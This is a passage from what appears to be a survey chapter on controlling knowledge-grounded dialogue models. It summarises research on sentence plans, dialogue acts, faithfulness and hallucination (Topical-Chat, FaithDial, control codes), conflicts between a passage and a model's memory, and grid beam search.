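There is less evidence that adding a phrase to a passage improves replies, because the judges never compared the combined model with one that had only the web page. Wu and colleagues did measure the probability each model assigned to the right names and other details. They picked one detail from each of 100 human replies, excluding any that appeared in the key phrases. On average, the model with only the web page assigned the detail 89% of the probability that the combined model did, and the model with only the phrases assigned it 77%.

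In one conversation about most known serial killers coming from the United States, the key phrase was "law enforcement". Given only the phrase, the model wrote that the country had a large number of law enforcement officers. The combined model wrote that law enforcement there "is not very good at detecting serial killers", which is close to the web page's point that a fragmented system struggles to connect similar murders. But a reply can contain the phrase and still garble the source. Given the phrase "artificially" and a sentence about an artificially made element, the combined model produced a reply about "a chemical that artificially produces atomic elements".

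For the automatic version, one method took the two most frequent noun phrases from the parts of the page that best matched the conversation, and another used a model trained to answer questions. Human judges preferred the automatic system to the uncontrolled model (32% to 20–21%), but the uncontrolled model had neither the phrases nor the passage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the phrases.

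### Conversations with a reading list

A key phrase affects what a reply contains but not whether it asks, informs or acknowledges. To control both, researchers needed conversations that combined facts with ordinary social exchanges. At Amazon, Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues collected about 11,000 such conversations for *Topical-Chat*. They cover eight broad topics, including fashion, politics, sports and films.

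Two crowdworkers each received a reading list and then chatted for at least 20 turns. A typical list had a *Washington Post* article, the openings of Wikipedia articles about three people or things mentioned in the *Post* article, and some fun facts from Reddit. Some pairs had the same list, while in others each partner had facts the other lacked. Either partner could inform the other or change the subject, since neither had a fixed role, unlike the expert and the learner in Wizard of Wikipedia.

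Early models trained on this collection used the facts poorly. Giving a model a sentence from the reading list raised its average score for using the facts from 0.08 to 0.63 out of 3, compared with 1.92 for people. The share of replies on topic rose from 60% to 69%, but the share that raters could understand fell from 87% to 78%. The program chose the sentence by comparing the reading list with the human's reply, so it was an oracle signal.

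### A plan for each sentence

A reply can use a relevant fact and still be awkward. *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems* (Hedayatnia, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two people discussing cold benches at football games. If one of them announces that the NFL has no rule against female players, the change of subject is abrupt. It is smoother to agree about the benches, ask whether the other person follows the NFL, and then mention this fact.

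Their system therefore plans each sentence separately. A plan for the smoother reply could look like this.

| Sentence | Act | Topic | Passage | Use the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acknowledge | Sports | NFL rule | No |
| 2 | State | Sports | NFL rule | No |
| 3 | Ask | Sports | NFL rule | No |
| 4 | State | Sports | NFL rule | Yes |

The model receives the conversation and the first row of the plan, and writes one sentence. The program adds this sentence to the conversation, and the model uses the updated conversation and the second row to write the next one. This continues until the plan has no more rows. Because the model's input includes the sentences it has already written, the fourth sentence can follow on from the question in the third.

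Programs labelled the training conversations automatically. One tagged the acts, with an F1 of only 0.54 on 100 turns that people had labelled by hand. Another linked each human sentence to the reading-list sentence with the most similar words. It represented each sentence as a list of word weights and computed

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 for sentences with no words in common and 1 for sentences with the same words in the same proportions. If the best match scored below 0.2, the program recorded that the person had not used the reading list.

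### How well the model followed the plan

For the first test, Hedayatnia and colleagues took the plans from the human replies. They checked by hand how often each model performed the planned act and used the planned passage.

| Input besides the conversation | Acts performed | Passages used |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Passage and acts | 69.1% | 47.0% |
| Passage, acts and use-passage flag | 80.6% | 52.1% |
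| Passage, acts, flag and topic | 77.8% | 47.4% |

The first model received no dialogue acts but still got 59.4% of them right, because most sentences in these conversations are statements and a model that mainly writes statements will often match the plan. The gain from planning is therefore the rise from 59.4% to 80.6%.

Using the passage was harder, and even the best model did so only about half the time. If success with the act and the passage were independent, both would be right in 42% of the sentences that called for both (0.806 × 0.521).

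The flag raised the dialogue act score by more than 11 percentage points, even though it applies only to the passage. Without the flag, the model received the same passage for every sentence, including those that only had to acknowledge something. Having a fact in the input probably makes the model more likely to state it, so removing the fact makes the other acts easier to produce.

Adding the topic lowered both scores. A broad label like "sports" adds little information when the model already has a passage about the NFL.

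Giving the best model the dialogue acts of earlier turns as well improved its predictions of the human's words, lowering perplexity from 12.66 to 12.25. But it performed only 68.1% of the planned acts, down from 80.6%, so choosing the model with the lowest perplexity would have meant losing a good deal of control.

### Rules against a learned policy

In a real conversation, the system has to make its own plan. Xu and colleagues had already trained a policy to choose dialogue acts, but their chatbot didn't have to work knowledge passages into its replies. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared a trained policy with hand-written rules.

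The rules depend on the other person's last act and on whether the best-matching passage has changed since the previous turn. After a statement, for example, the system may acknowledge it and then either make a statement of its own or ask a yes-no question. The learned policy is a neural network trained to predict which acts a person would use next. Two other policies ask questions at a fixed rate of 65.7%, the rate that See and colleagues' raters found most engaging.

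Crowdworkers saw 200 conversations and chose the more appropriate of two replies. The model without a plan received a passage and wrote its whole reply at once.

| Comparison | Preferred first | No preference | Preferred second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules or no plan | 40.8% | 30.3% | 28.9% |
| Learned policy or no plan | 25.1% | 35.7% | 39.2% |
| Hand-written rules or fixed rate of yes-no questions | 54.2% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
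| Hand-written rules or fixed rate of mixed questions | 54.1% | 7.4% | 38.3% |
| Hand-written rules or human reply | 16.7% | 35.3% | 48.0% |

Replies were worse with the learned policy than with no plan. Hedayatnia and colleagues suspect that the many statements in the training data made it hard for the network to learn the other dialogue acts. A better network or more balanced data might have changed the result, so it doesn't show that rules are always better.

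The comparison with fixed question rates is hard to interpret because, after the opening turn, the fixed-rate policies planned only one sentence per reply, while the hand-written rules planned two. Crowdworkers may have preferred the two-sentence replies because these could both acknowledge the other person and ask a question. The evaluation also differed from that of See and colleagues, who measured enjoyment over whole conversations, while these crowdworkers judged one reply at a time.

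Word overlap again did not match people's preferences. People preferred replies from the hand-written rules to those from the model without a plan, although the rules' replies had a lower F1 (0.14 compared with 0.18). The replies in these comparisons came from the version that received earlier acts, while a different version performed 80.6% of its acts.

### Using acts and topics to choose the passage

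In Hedayatnia and colleagues' system, dialogue acts and topics shape the reply after the program has chosen a passage. Acts and topics can also help choose the passage. For example, if someone has just changed the subject, the passage used for the previous reply is unlikely to be useful again.

In *Policy-driven Knowledge Selection and Response Generation for Document-grounded Dialogue*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled every turn with one of four acts: inform, question, directive or commissive. They also recorded whether the speaker was discussing the original topic, starting a new one or following the other person to a new one. Their model takes these labels and the last three turns as input, then selects a sentence and predicts the act and topic move of the reply. The table shows how often it selected the same sentence as the human.

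| Labels | Wizard of Wikipedia, familiar topics | Wizard of Wikipedia, new topics | Film conversations | Questions about documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 25.2% | 32.9% | 56.0% |
| Acts | 28.9% | 28.0% | 33.9% | 57.9% |
| Topic moves | 28.8% | 28.1% | 35.3% | 57.7% |
| Both | 30.7% | 29.7% | 36.1% | 59.6% |

Dialogue-act and topic-move labels both helped on all three collections, and they helped most together. The gain was small but consistent, at 3 to 5 percentage points. Topic moves were more useful than acts in the film conversations, where the people writing the replies had mostly added a few words to a sentence from the source. Nearly every reply in that collection gives information, so the act label adds little.

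The labels also control how much the model relies on the passage. For a reply that informs and starts a new topic, the program multiplies the attention on the passage by 4. For a question about a topic the other person has just introduced, it leaves the attention unchanged. If the passage and the conversation each had half the attention, multiplying by 4 would give the passage 80%.

Ma and colleagues set these weights by hand after trying to have the model learn them. When they supplied the sentence the human had chosen, the hand-set weights gave a word-overlap F1 of 38.2, against 36.8 for the best learned version. But a constant weight of 1, which changes nothing, scored 38.0. They also chose the hand-set weights using the same test conversations, which slightly favours those weights. The labels therefore seem much more useful for choosing a passage than for deciding how heavily to rely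 on it.

Even with both kinds of label, the full system scored an F1 of 24.3 on familiar topics, compared with 38.2 when it was given the human's sentence. Part of that gap exists because the human's sentence reveals the reply, but choosing the wrong passage still lowers the score far more than the labels raise it.

### When signals get in each other's way

Two signals can each be easy to follow alone but hard to follow together. Systems that adjust word scores usually combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, as Shin and colleagues note. For signals c₁ and c₂,

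p(word | x, c₁, c₂) ∝ p(word | x) × p(c₁ | text so far) × p(c₂ | text so far)

Suppose a reply should ask a question and use the passage about ornamental plants. The model gives "Do" and "Europeans" equal probability as the first word. A question is more likely after "Do" (0.8 compared with 0.1), while a fact from the passage is more likely after "Europeans" (0.9 compared with 0.1). Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 for "Do" and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 for "Europeans". The two words score almost the same, although either signal alone would strongly favor one of them.

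Increasing the control strength doesn't solve this, because Shin and colleagues found that stronger control made the grammar worse with several signals, as it did with one. Planning separate sentences avoids some of these conflicts, because the system can state the fact in one sentence and ask the question in the next.

*LingGen* (2024) describes a model that controls up to 40 measurable features of a text at once. Controlling several related features together sometimes made each easier to control, but some pairs were so hard to satisfy together that the designer might have to relax one. The work is on general text rather than dialogue, so it doesn't show which conversational signals conflict.

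Two studies from the same university combined a plan with knowledge and found different effects. Both used conversations that lead the user towards a recommendation, such as a song. In *Pseudo-Siamese Network for Planning in Target-Oriented Proactive Dialogues*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) planned a sequence of actions and topics, for instance from a question about the singer Leslie Cheung to playing one of his songs. One part of their network plans forwards from the current turn, another plans backwards from the target, and a third combines the two. A small Llama model then writes each reply from the current step of the plan, the conversation and a set of facts.

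With the plan, the model reached its target 86.4% of the time, up from 65.1%, and its score for using the right knowledge rose from 50.4 to 57.3. The planner predicted the right action 97.1% of the time and the right topic 93.0%. Knowing the target of a planned conversation makes the next step easier to predict, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

The other study, *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (Li, Li and Kong, 2026), presents a model that predicts actions and topics for the next few turns and combines them into one signal. In conversations similar to the training data, removing this signal raised the share of missed targets from 17.1% to 24.5%, but it also raised the knowledge score from 49.6 to 52.5. The signal therefore helped the model reach its targets but somewhat weakened its use of facts. In less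 familiar conversations, removing the signal also led to more missed targets but left the knowledge score almost unchanged.

This may be because Kang and colleagues gave their model only the current step, described in words, while the other system mixed in steps from later turns. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Large models that received the plan's target only in a prompt reached it far more often than the small trained model. In the less familiar Chinese conversations, Qwen with 32 billion parameters missed 1.0% of targets, compared with 20.2% for the small model. Qwen's word-overlap F1 was lower, at 30.4 compared with 44.3, and Li, Li and Kong take this as a sign that it forced the target on the user abruptly. But low overlap can't show that. Their human judges compared only the small model with its untreated counterpart, so nobody checked whether Qwen's conversations felt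 forced.

### Plans written in words

A large language model can write a plan in ordinary sentences. *PsyProbe* (2026) describes a counselling system that first chooses the acts for its reply and then writes a short plan for each. The plan for an open question might include a goal, such as finding out how a problem affects daily life, a list of what to cover, and instructions to be empathic and avoid judgement. These plans resemble the sentence plans of Hedayatnia and colleagues but can specify much more than a label.

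The plan can also contain the fact itself. In *Reason first, then respond*, a model first writes a sentence containing the knowledge for the reply, then writes the reply from that sentence and the conversation. When the researchers replaced the sentence, the reply changed to match. A designer can therefore correct a mistake in the sentence before it reaches the user, but an uncorrected mistake can pass into the reply.

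More detailed plans can be more useful, at least in teaching. Petukhova and Kochmar (2025), in *Intent Matters*, trained a language model on maths tutoring conversations labelled with eleven teaching intents instead of the original four. The more detailed labels led to replies that followed good teaching practice more closely.

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) studies conversations with a fixed goal, in which a system has to gather information before committing to an answer. It separates the choice of the next action from the decision to commit. Replacing the planned actions with random ones did more harm than replacing the language model's final decision with a simple rule. A language model working without an explicit plan also did poorly.

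Learned policies have become more competitive since 2020. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) presents a tutor in which a small policy chooses the next concept from a map of up to 20, arranged by prerequisite. A large language model then teaches the concept through questions. The combination beat hand-written rules and leading language models that planned and taught on their own.

This policy learned by trial and error which sequences helped students progress, whereas the policy that lost to hand-written rules in 2020 had learned to imitate people's next acts. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the tasks also vary greatly, and a language model played all the students.

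Tests with real learners can be less encouraging. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of tutoring systems, describes one in which two AI agents follow a lesson script that a teacher can edit. Students found it more engaging than reading the material but didn't learn significantly more in the short term.

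## Faithfulness to the source and factual truth

A plan can specify which fact a model should use, but the model may still misstate it, and the source may be wrong.

A reply is faithful if the grounding passage supports everything in it, true if it matches the facts, and relevant if it responds to what the other person wrote. Suppose the tomato grower asks, "How often should I water them in July?" and the passage is "Tomatoes in pots may need water every day in hot weather. The plant is native to Italy." The passage's second sentence is false, because tomatoes come from South America.

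| Reply | Faithful | True | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tomato is native to Italy. | Yes | No | No |
| Potatoes belong to the same plant family. | No | Yes | No |
| Once a month is plenty. | No | No | Yes |
| They may need it every day when it's hot. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, define faithfulness using entailment. If K is the set of source statements the model receives, a reply u is faithful when K has a non-empty subset Γ such that

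Γ ⊨ u

This means u must be true if every statement in Γ is true. "They need water every day in July" does not meet this condition, because July may be cool.

The definition does not require K to be true. If sources in K contradict each other, such as "The shop opens on Sundays" and "The shop never opens on Sundays", then K entails every statement, including unrelated ones. A system that reads several web pages therefore needs a separate rule for contradictions.

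### From a true passage to a true reply

The case for grounding a chatbot in passages rests on a short argument:

1. The passage is true.
2. The reply contains only what the passage supports.
3. Therefore the reply is true.

The conclusion follows if "supports" means "entails", but not if it only means "makes likely", because a likely claim can still be false. The argument also doesn't cover relevance, so a reply can meet both conditions without answering the question.

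The first premise is fairly safe for a company's own manual but much less so for the open web. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots with addresses in every US county for the *Washington Post* story *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a mistake from a website it cited, which had put the county in the wrong congressional district. The website's owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", and the site labels much of its content as AI-generated.

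Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots gave no congressional district 48% of the time and gave the wrong one in 22% of the rest. Schaul and Duncan blame many of the guides' mistakes on websites with false information but don't give a number, so some of the wrong districts may come from chatbots misreading good sources.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots with more than 3,100 news questions. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. Such outlets can get dates and names right, but comparing a reply with its source won't reveal that the source is slanted.

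### What people do with a passage

Even replies written by people often say things their source doesn't support. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, examined the 73,571 training replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, where each human reply comes with the source sentence its writer chose. Of these replies, 44% used the first person, and an automatic checker judged only 23% to be entailed by the chosen sentence.

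In one conversation about basketball, the chosen sentence says only that the San Antonio Spurs are a professional team based in Texas, but the person's reply is about watching them from box seats with a fajita buffet. That reply is fine from a person, but a model trained on such replies learns to describe experiences it never had.

### Three codes and up to ten attempts

Rashkin and colleagues kept all these replies and taught the model to tell the different kinds apart through conditional training, using control codes like those in CTRL. A program gives each training reply three codes.

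| Code | How the program sets it in training | Setting in use |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Looks for words such as "I" and "my" | No first person |
| Lexical precision | Computes the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage, then sorts replies into three groups | High |
| Entailment | Asks a classifier whether the passage entails the reply | Entailed |

The settings never change in use, so the system needs no policy to predict them, and the codes contain no information about the human's reply in a test. But the passage was still an oracle signal, because it was the sentence the human had chosen.

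They also tried resampling, in which the program generates a reply, runs the same three checks on it, and tries again if the reply fails any of them, up to ten times. This method can be used with a model that can't be retrained.

The table shows results for T5, a Google text-generation model that newer ones have long outperformed, on topics that also appeared in the training data. The first two rows are automatic measures, and the rest are human ratings from 1 to 5.

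| Measure | No control | Codes | Resampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first person | 51.1% | 99.7% | 77.5% | 99.8% |
| Judged entailed | 45.1% | 89.0% | 74.7% | 94.0% |
| Faithfulness | 3.66 | 4.64 | 4.14 | 4.42 |
| Objectivity | 2.82 | 4.53 | 3.82 | 4.30 |
| Relevance | 4.84 | 4.66 | 4.77 | 4.82 |

The automatic measures are biased towards the controlled systems, because the same measures were also used to assign the control codes and choose which replies to resample, so the human ratings are better evidence. Three people rated each of 100 replies per version and found the replies written with control codes much more faithful but slightly less relevant.

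Adding resampling to the codes raised the share of replies judged entailed from 89.0% to 94.0%, but the human rating of faithfulness fell from 4.64 to 4.42. Resampling keeps any reply that the checker passes, including those it passes by mistake, so the automatic score overstates the gain. This doesn't explain why the human rating fell, but with only 100 replies per version, some of the fall may be chance.

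Each control code also improved properties other than the one it targeted. In a separest test on development data, using only the code for avoiding the first person raised the share of replies judged entailed from 44.4% to 65.1%, presumably because Wikipedia rarely supports personal remarks.

Two other results suggest that much of this benefit is possible without codes. Rashkin and colleagues trained an ordinary T5 on only the roughly 12,000 replies that passed all three checks, and the checker classified 91.9% of its output as entailed. That is a higher share than with codes alone, although nobody rated this version by hand. The uncontrolled model dodecaDialogue, trained on several kinds of conversation, got a human faithfulness rating of 4.37. The advantage of codes is that the same model can switch back to a chattier style.

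The three measures had almost no correlation with human ratings of relevance (between −0.03 and 0.05). Although lexical precision only counts words, its correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was 0.83, higher than the entailment classifier's 0.68.

### Who invented the grill?

In one test conversation, someone asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill he promotes. The passage is "the concept for the grill was created by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". GPT-2, the second model in the study, used both codes and resampling and replied, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

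This reply contains the right name but gives the wrong answer. The table compares it with the answer Rashkin and colleagues suggest and with GPT-2's reply with resampling but no codes.

| Reply | Words found in the passage | Lexical precision |
|---|---|---|
| "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois" | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| "No, it was Michael Boehm." | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| "no, but the concept for the grill was created by michael boehm of batavia" | 12 of 14 | 0.86 |

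The wrong answer and the suggested one have the same precision. Changing "no" to "yes" in the last reply would reverse its meaning but leave its score at 0.86, since neither word is in the passage. The voice check can't distinguish between the replies either, because none of them uses the first person.

The entailment check should do better, but it compares only the reply and the passage. Without the question, "yes" has no definite meaning and "he" could be anyone. Expanding the reply to "George Foreman invented the grill himself" would give the checker a statement it could test. Even then, the passage credits the concept to somebody else without mentioning Foreman, so the checker would have to infer that he didn't invent the grill.

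The controls can also make a reply faithful but awkward as an answer. Someone asked when a chemist had made Chanel's first perfume, and T5 without controls replied that "he was making it in the 1920s". With controls, it copied a sentence about a scent for the flapper and the liberated spirit of the decade.

### Is it the data or the model?

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether models make things up because their training conversations contain made-up information or because of how the models work. Two linguists sorted 200 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 200 replies from each of several models trained on that dataset. They called a reply uncooperative if its source passage supported it but it was misleading or didn't fit the conversation.

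| Writer | Partly or wholly hallucinated | Faithful and cooperative | Faithful but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-2 with Rashkin and colleagues' codes | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

The remaining replies were generic, such as "Sounds good". Human replies were no more faithful in the two other collections the linguists examined. Hallucinations appeared in 63.9% of the Topical-Chat replies and 66.5% of the replies in a set of film conversations.

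Dziri and colleagues count any opinion, feeling or experience that the passage doesn't support as a hallucination, so these figures don't mean that most of the human replies were false. Such disclosures made up about half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia. A crowdworker who writes "I love surfing" may be telling the truth, but the sentence is false when a chatbot learns to repeat it.

The study attributes hallucination to both the data and the models, because GPT-2 hallucinated even more than the people it learned from. The size of the increase is uncertain, since crowdworkers who sorted a larger sample of 4,000 human replies put the human rate at 74.4%, which would shrink the increase from 19 percentage points to 7. Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase but did not test them, including that a model builds on its own earlier words and that training forces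 it to give some probability to every human reply, however unfaithful.

The codes more than halved GPT-2's hallucination rate, but most of the faithful replies were uncooperative, often because the model had copied large parts of the passage. Only 19.5% of its replies were both faithful and cooperative, a smaller share than for the human writers. This is much worse than the original study's relevance rating of 4.66 out of 5. Some of the difference may be because the earlier raters judged T5 and used a scale instead of sorting replies into categories.

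On Topical-Chat, GPT-2 with codes still hallucinated in 65.2% of its replies, about as often as people did.

### Correcting the training conversations

If the training data is part of the problem, one remedy is to rewrite it. For FaithDial, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues had crowdworkers edit 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations so that the expert's replies followed from the chosen sentence. In one conversation, a learner who is afraid of sharks asks whether the expert surfs. The expert originally says they love surfing, but in the edited version explains that it is a bot and can't surf, then offers a fact about surfing from the passage.

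The crowdworkers changed 84.7% of the expert's replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original collection.

The edits also made it possible to train a model on contrasting pairs. For each conversation, the model receives a faithful reply and up to eight unfaithful ones, some of them made by changing a verb or a name in the passage and generating a reply from the altered version. An extra term in the training loss is

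−log [exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′)]

where c is the list of numbers for the conversation and passage, x⁺ is the list for the faithful reply, and the sum covers all the candidates. With one unfaithful candidate and products of 2 for the faithful reply and 0 for the other, the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If the products were the other way round, it would be 2.13. Training therefore moves faithful replies closer to the conversation and pushes unfaithful ones away.

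Three people rated each of 200 replies from every version of T5. They scored cooperativeness and engagingness from 1 to 4, but only for replies they considered faithful.

| Training data and method | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Original, with codes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| FaithDial, with codes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
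| FaithDial, with contrasting pairs | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Correcting the data reduced hallucinations more than adding control codes did. It also made the faithful replies more cooperative, whereas the codes made them less cooperative. The contrasting pairs reduced hallucinations only slightly further but produced the best conversation.

The gain from training on FaithDial was smaller outside Wizard of Wikipedia. On Topical-Chat, T5's hallucination rate was 71.4% when it was trained on Topical-Chat itself and 41.0% when it was trained on FaithDial. Its cooperativeness score was also lower with FaithDial, at 3.07 compared with 3.53.

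FaithDial also trained models to tell the user when the passage didn't contain an answer. The version trained with contrasting pairs responded suitably to 83.2% of unanswerable questions, against 33.3% for a version trained on the original data. The training methods also differed, so the new data may not account for the whole gap.

### Checkers make mistakes too

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect unfaithful replies. It flagged only 4.3% of the replies from the T5 trained on FaithDial, while people found hallucinations in 23.2%, so the classifier's result greatly understates the problem.

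Entailment checkers usually learn from pairs of ordinary sentences that people have labelled as entailed, contradictory or neither. A checker trained on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, was 93.1% accurate on new pairs from the same collection but 61.1% accurate on BEGIN, a test made of replies from conversations. Rashkin and colleagues used the same kind of checker for their codes. Training on FaithDial's edits instead of MNLI raised accuracy on BEGIN to 71.6%.

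Errors like these matter more when a system uses the checker to choose its replies. Suppose 50 of 100 replies are faithful, and the checker passes 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the unfaithful ones. It passes 45 faithful replies and 15 unfaithful ones. The checker counts all 60 as faithful, but a quarter of them are not.

A large language model can serve as the checker, but what it learned in training can interfere. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example in which a passage says that a toothache can be treated at home and recommends motor oil and sandpaper. The test was whether a model could follow the passage, so the model was right to repeat the advice. GPT-4o, acting as judge, had to compare the reply with the expected answer, "Yes", but marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. It had judged whether the reply was true instead of whether it agreed with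 the passage.

On 50 examples, the kappa for agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the annotators themselves. In HalluHard, the test of long conversations with web search, two annotators agreed on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time, so no automatic judge could be expected to match both of them much more often than that.

### The right source for the wrong claim

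For HalluHard's questions about research, Fan and colleagues report wrong citations separately from claims that the cited source doesn't support.

| Model | Wrong citation | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Many of the models' claims stayed unsupported even with search, partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that sees only a title and a summary can cite a paper correctly but can't report its details. Newer models that read whole documents may do much better.

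Search didn't help in every field. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated slightly more often with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). More reasoning also had mixed effects. Without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, but it was higher with a medium amount than with a little. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between its lowest and highest settings.

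Hallucinations increase in later turns partly because models repeat their earlier errors. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn came up again later. Programming conversations, however, had fewer hallucinations in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this is because programmers start with a broad request and then ask about smaller and smaller problems, where models have less opportunity to make things up.

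In a separate test with short questions, models were more likely to decline to answer when asked about an artwork or paper that didn't exist than about a real but obscure one, perhaps because the training data contained a few traces of the real one on which to base a guess.

### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

A model may also fail to follow a passage because it learned something different in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes this as one of three kinds of conflict. In the other two, passages contradict each other, or the model's memory is inconsistent, so it gives different answers when a question is reworded.

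Researchers have traced conflicts between passage and memory to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. Some heads mostly carry information from the passage, and others mostly recall what the model learned. *Memory vs. Context?* reviews work finding that heads can swap roles when the conflict changes only slightly, so switching off the recall heads may not reliably make a model faithful to the passage.

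Older studies disagreed about how often models follow a passage that conflicts with what they learned in training. In one, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, and in another they followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the difference comes from how the passages were constructed. The first study swapped one name in a real text, so the rest of the text still supported the original answer. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer throughout.

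His own experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with one invented sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the sentence. The last two rows come from a subset of 100 questions.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, then question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
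| Model has already given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 53.4% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 70.8% |

By default, these models are extremely faithful to a single sentence, even a false one. They resisted it more when they had already answered, especially on well-known subjects, where Claude's rate was 71.7% and GPT-5.5's was 71.0%. The instruction had the largest effect, and two of the three models almost always ignored the same false sentence when told to.

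A model that ignores a false sentence in a document can still answer incorrectly, because its own memory is often wrong too. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly and Claude 52.0%.

Sun and colleagues found instructions less effective. They gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with longer passages, many of them based on real sources that disagree. When told to rely on its own knowledge, the model chose the answer it had previously favoured in 89.2% of cases if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage made an implausible case for another answer, and 33.7% if the case was plausible. When told to use only the passage, the model was about 31 percentage points less accurate if the passage contained an implausible claim that contradicted its memory.

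Two differences between the experiments could explain this. A bare sentence is easier to dismiss than a well-argued passage, and Jeripity Venkata also warned the models that the document might contain errors. Real web pages are probably closer to the longer passages, so one line in a prompt may not protect a chatbot from a convincing false source.

Models also relied more on a passage when Sun and colleagues repeated it several times, and the models' remaining mistakes tended to match the answer that appeared most often. A false claim copied across several websites might have the same effect on a chatbot that reads them all.

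When a system supplies two contradictory passages, a good reply should mention both answers and explain the disagreement. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 on this when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was not.

Whether a model adopts a passage's answer also depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to do so for facts that change over time or that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted this better than its subject's fame. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse, that fame mattered and the number of edits to a subject's database entry made no difference, but his questions were mostly about facts that never change, such as who directed a film. An up-to-date passage is most useful for a question like who currently holds an office, but a model may also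 be most likely to keep its old answer to such a question.

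## What can be guaranteed and what is only made more likely

When Jeripity Venkata told three models to use only the document, all three followed the instruction on all 100 test questions. This is strong evidence but not a guarantee. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰), and the test doesn't cover other kinds of documents.

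How much a designer can promise depends on the method of control.

| Promise | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply has the property | A search that returns only replies with a required phrase | The program working as intended |
| At least 90% of replies have it | A filter that removes claims below a calibrated score | New questions resembling those used for calibration, with correct labels |
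| More replies have it than before | A control code, a prompt or a passage | Future use resembling past tests |

Control codes, prompts and passages make a property more common but can't guarantee it. As input to the network, they change the probability of each next word, but the network still gives every word some probability, so no reply is ruled out. Always taking the most probable word doesn't guarantee the property either, since that word may be the wrong one. Classifier guidance also only changes the probabilities, and the classifier it uses makes mistakes.

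Small risks add up over a long reply. If each word has an independent 0.1% chance of leading the reply away from the passage, about 9.5% of 100-word replies will stray from it. Prompting is still sensible when the model is capable, the instruction is easy and an occasional failure is acceptable, as Papay and Klinger note in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026).

### Forcing a phrase into the reply

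Suppose the tomato grower asks how often to water in July, and the designer wants the reply to contain "every day". Constrained decoding changes the search for words so that the program returns only replies containing that phrase. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) introduced a widely used version.

Grid beam search groups the partial replies of ordinary beam search by how many required words they contain, and keeps the best few in each group. It can extend a partial reply in three ways:

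- **Generate** adds a word that the model considers likely.
- **Start** adds the first word of a required phrase.
- **Continue** adds the next word of a phrase that the reply has begun. Until the phrase is complete, the program can't add anything else.

Here is how the program might build one reply.

| Step | Partial reply | Required words so far |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Water | 0 |
| Generate | Water them | 0 |
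| Start | Water them every | 1 |
| Continue | Water them every day | 2 |
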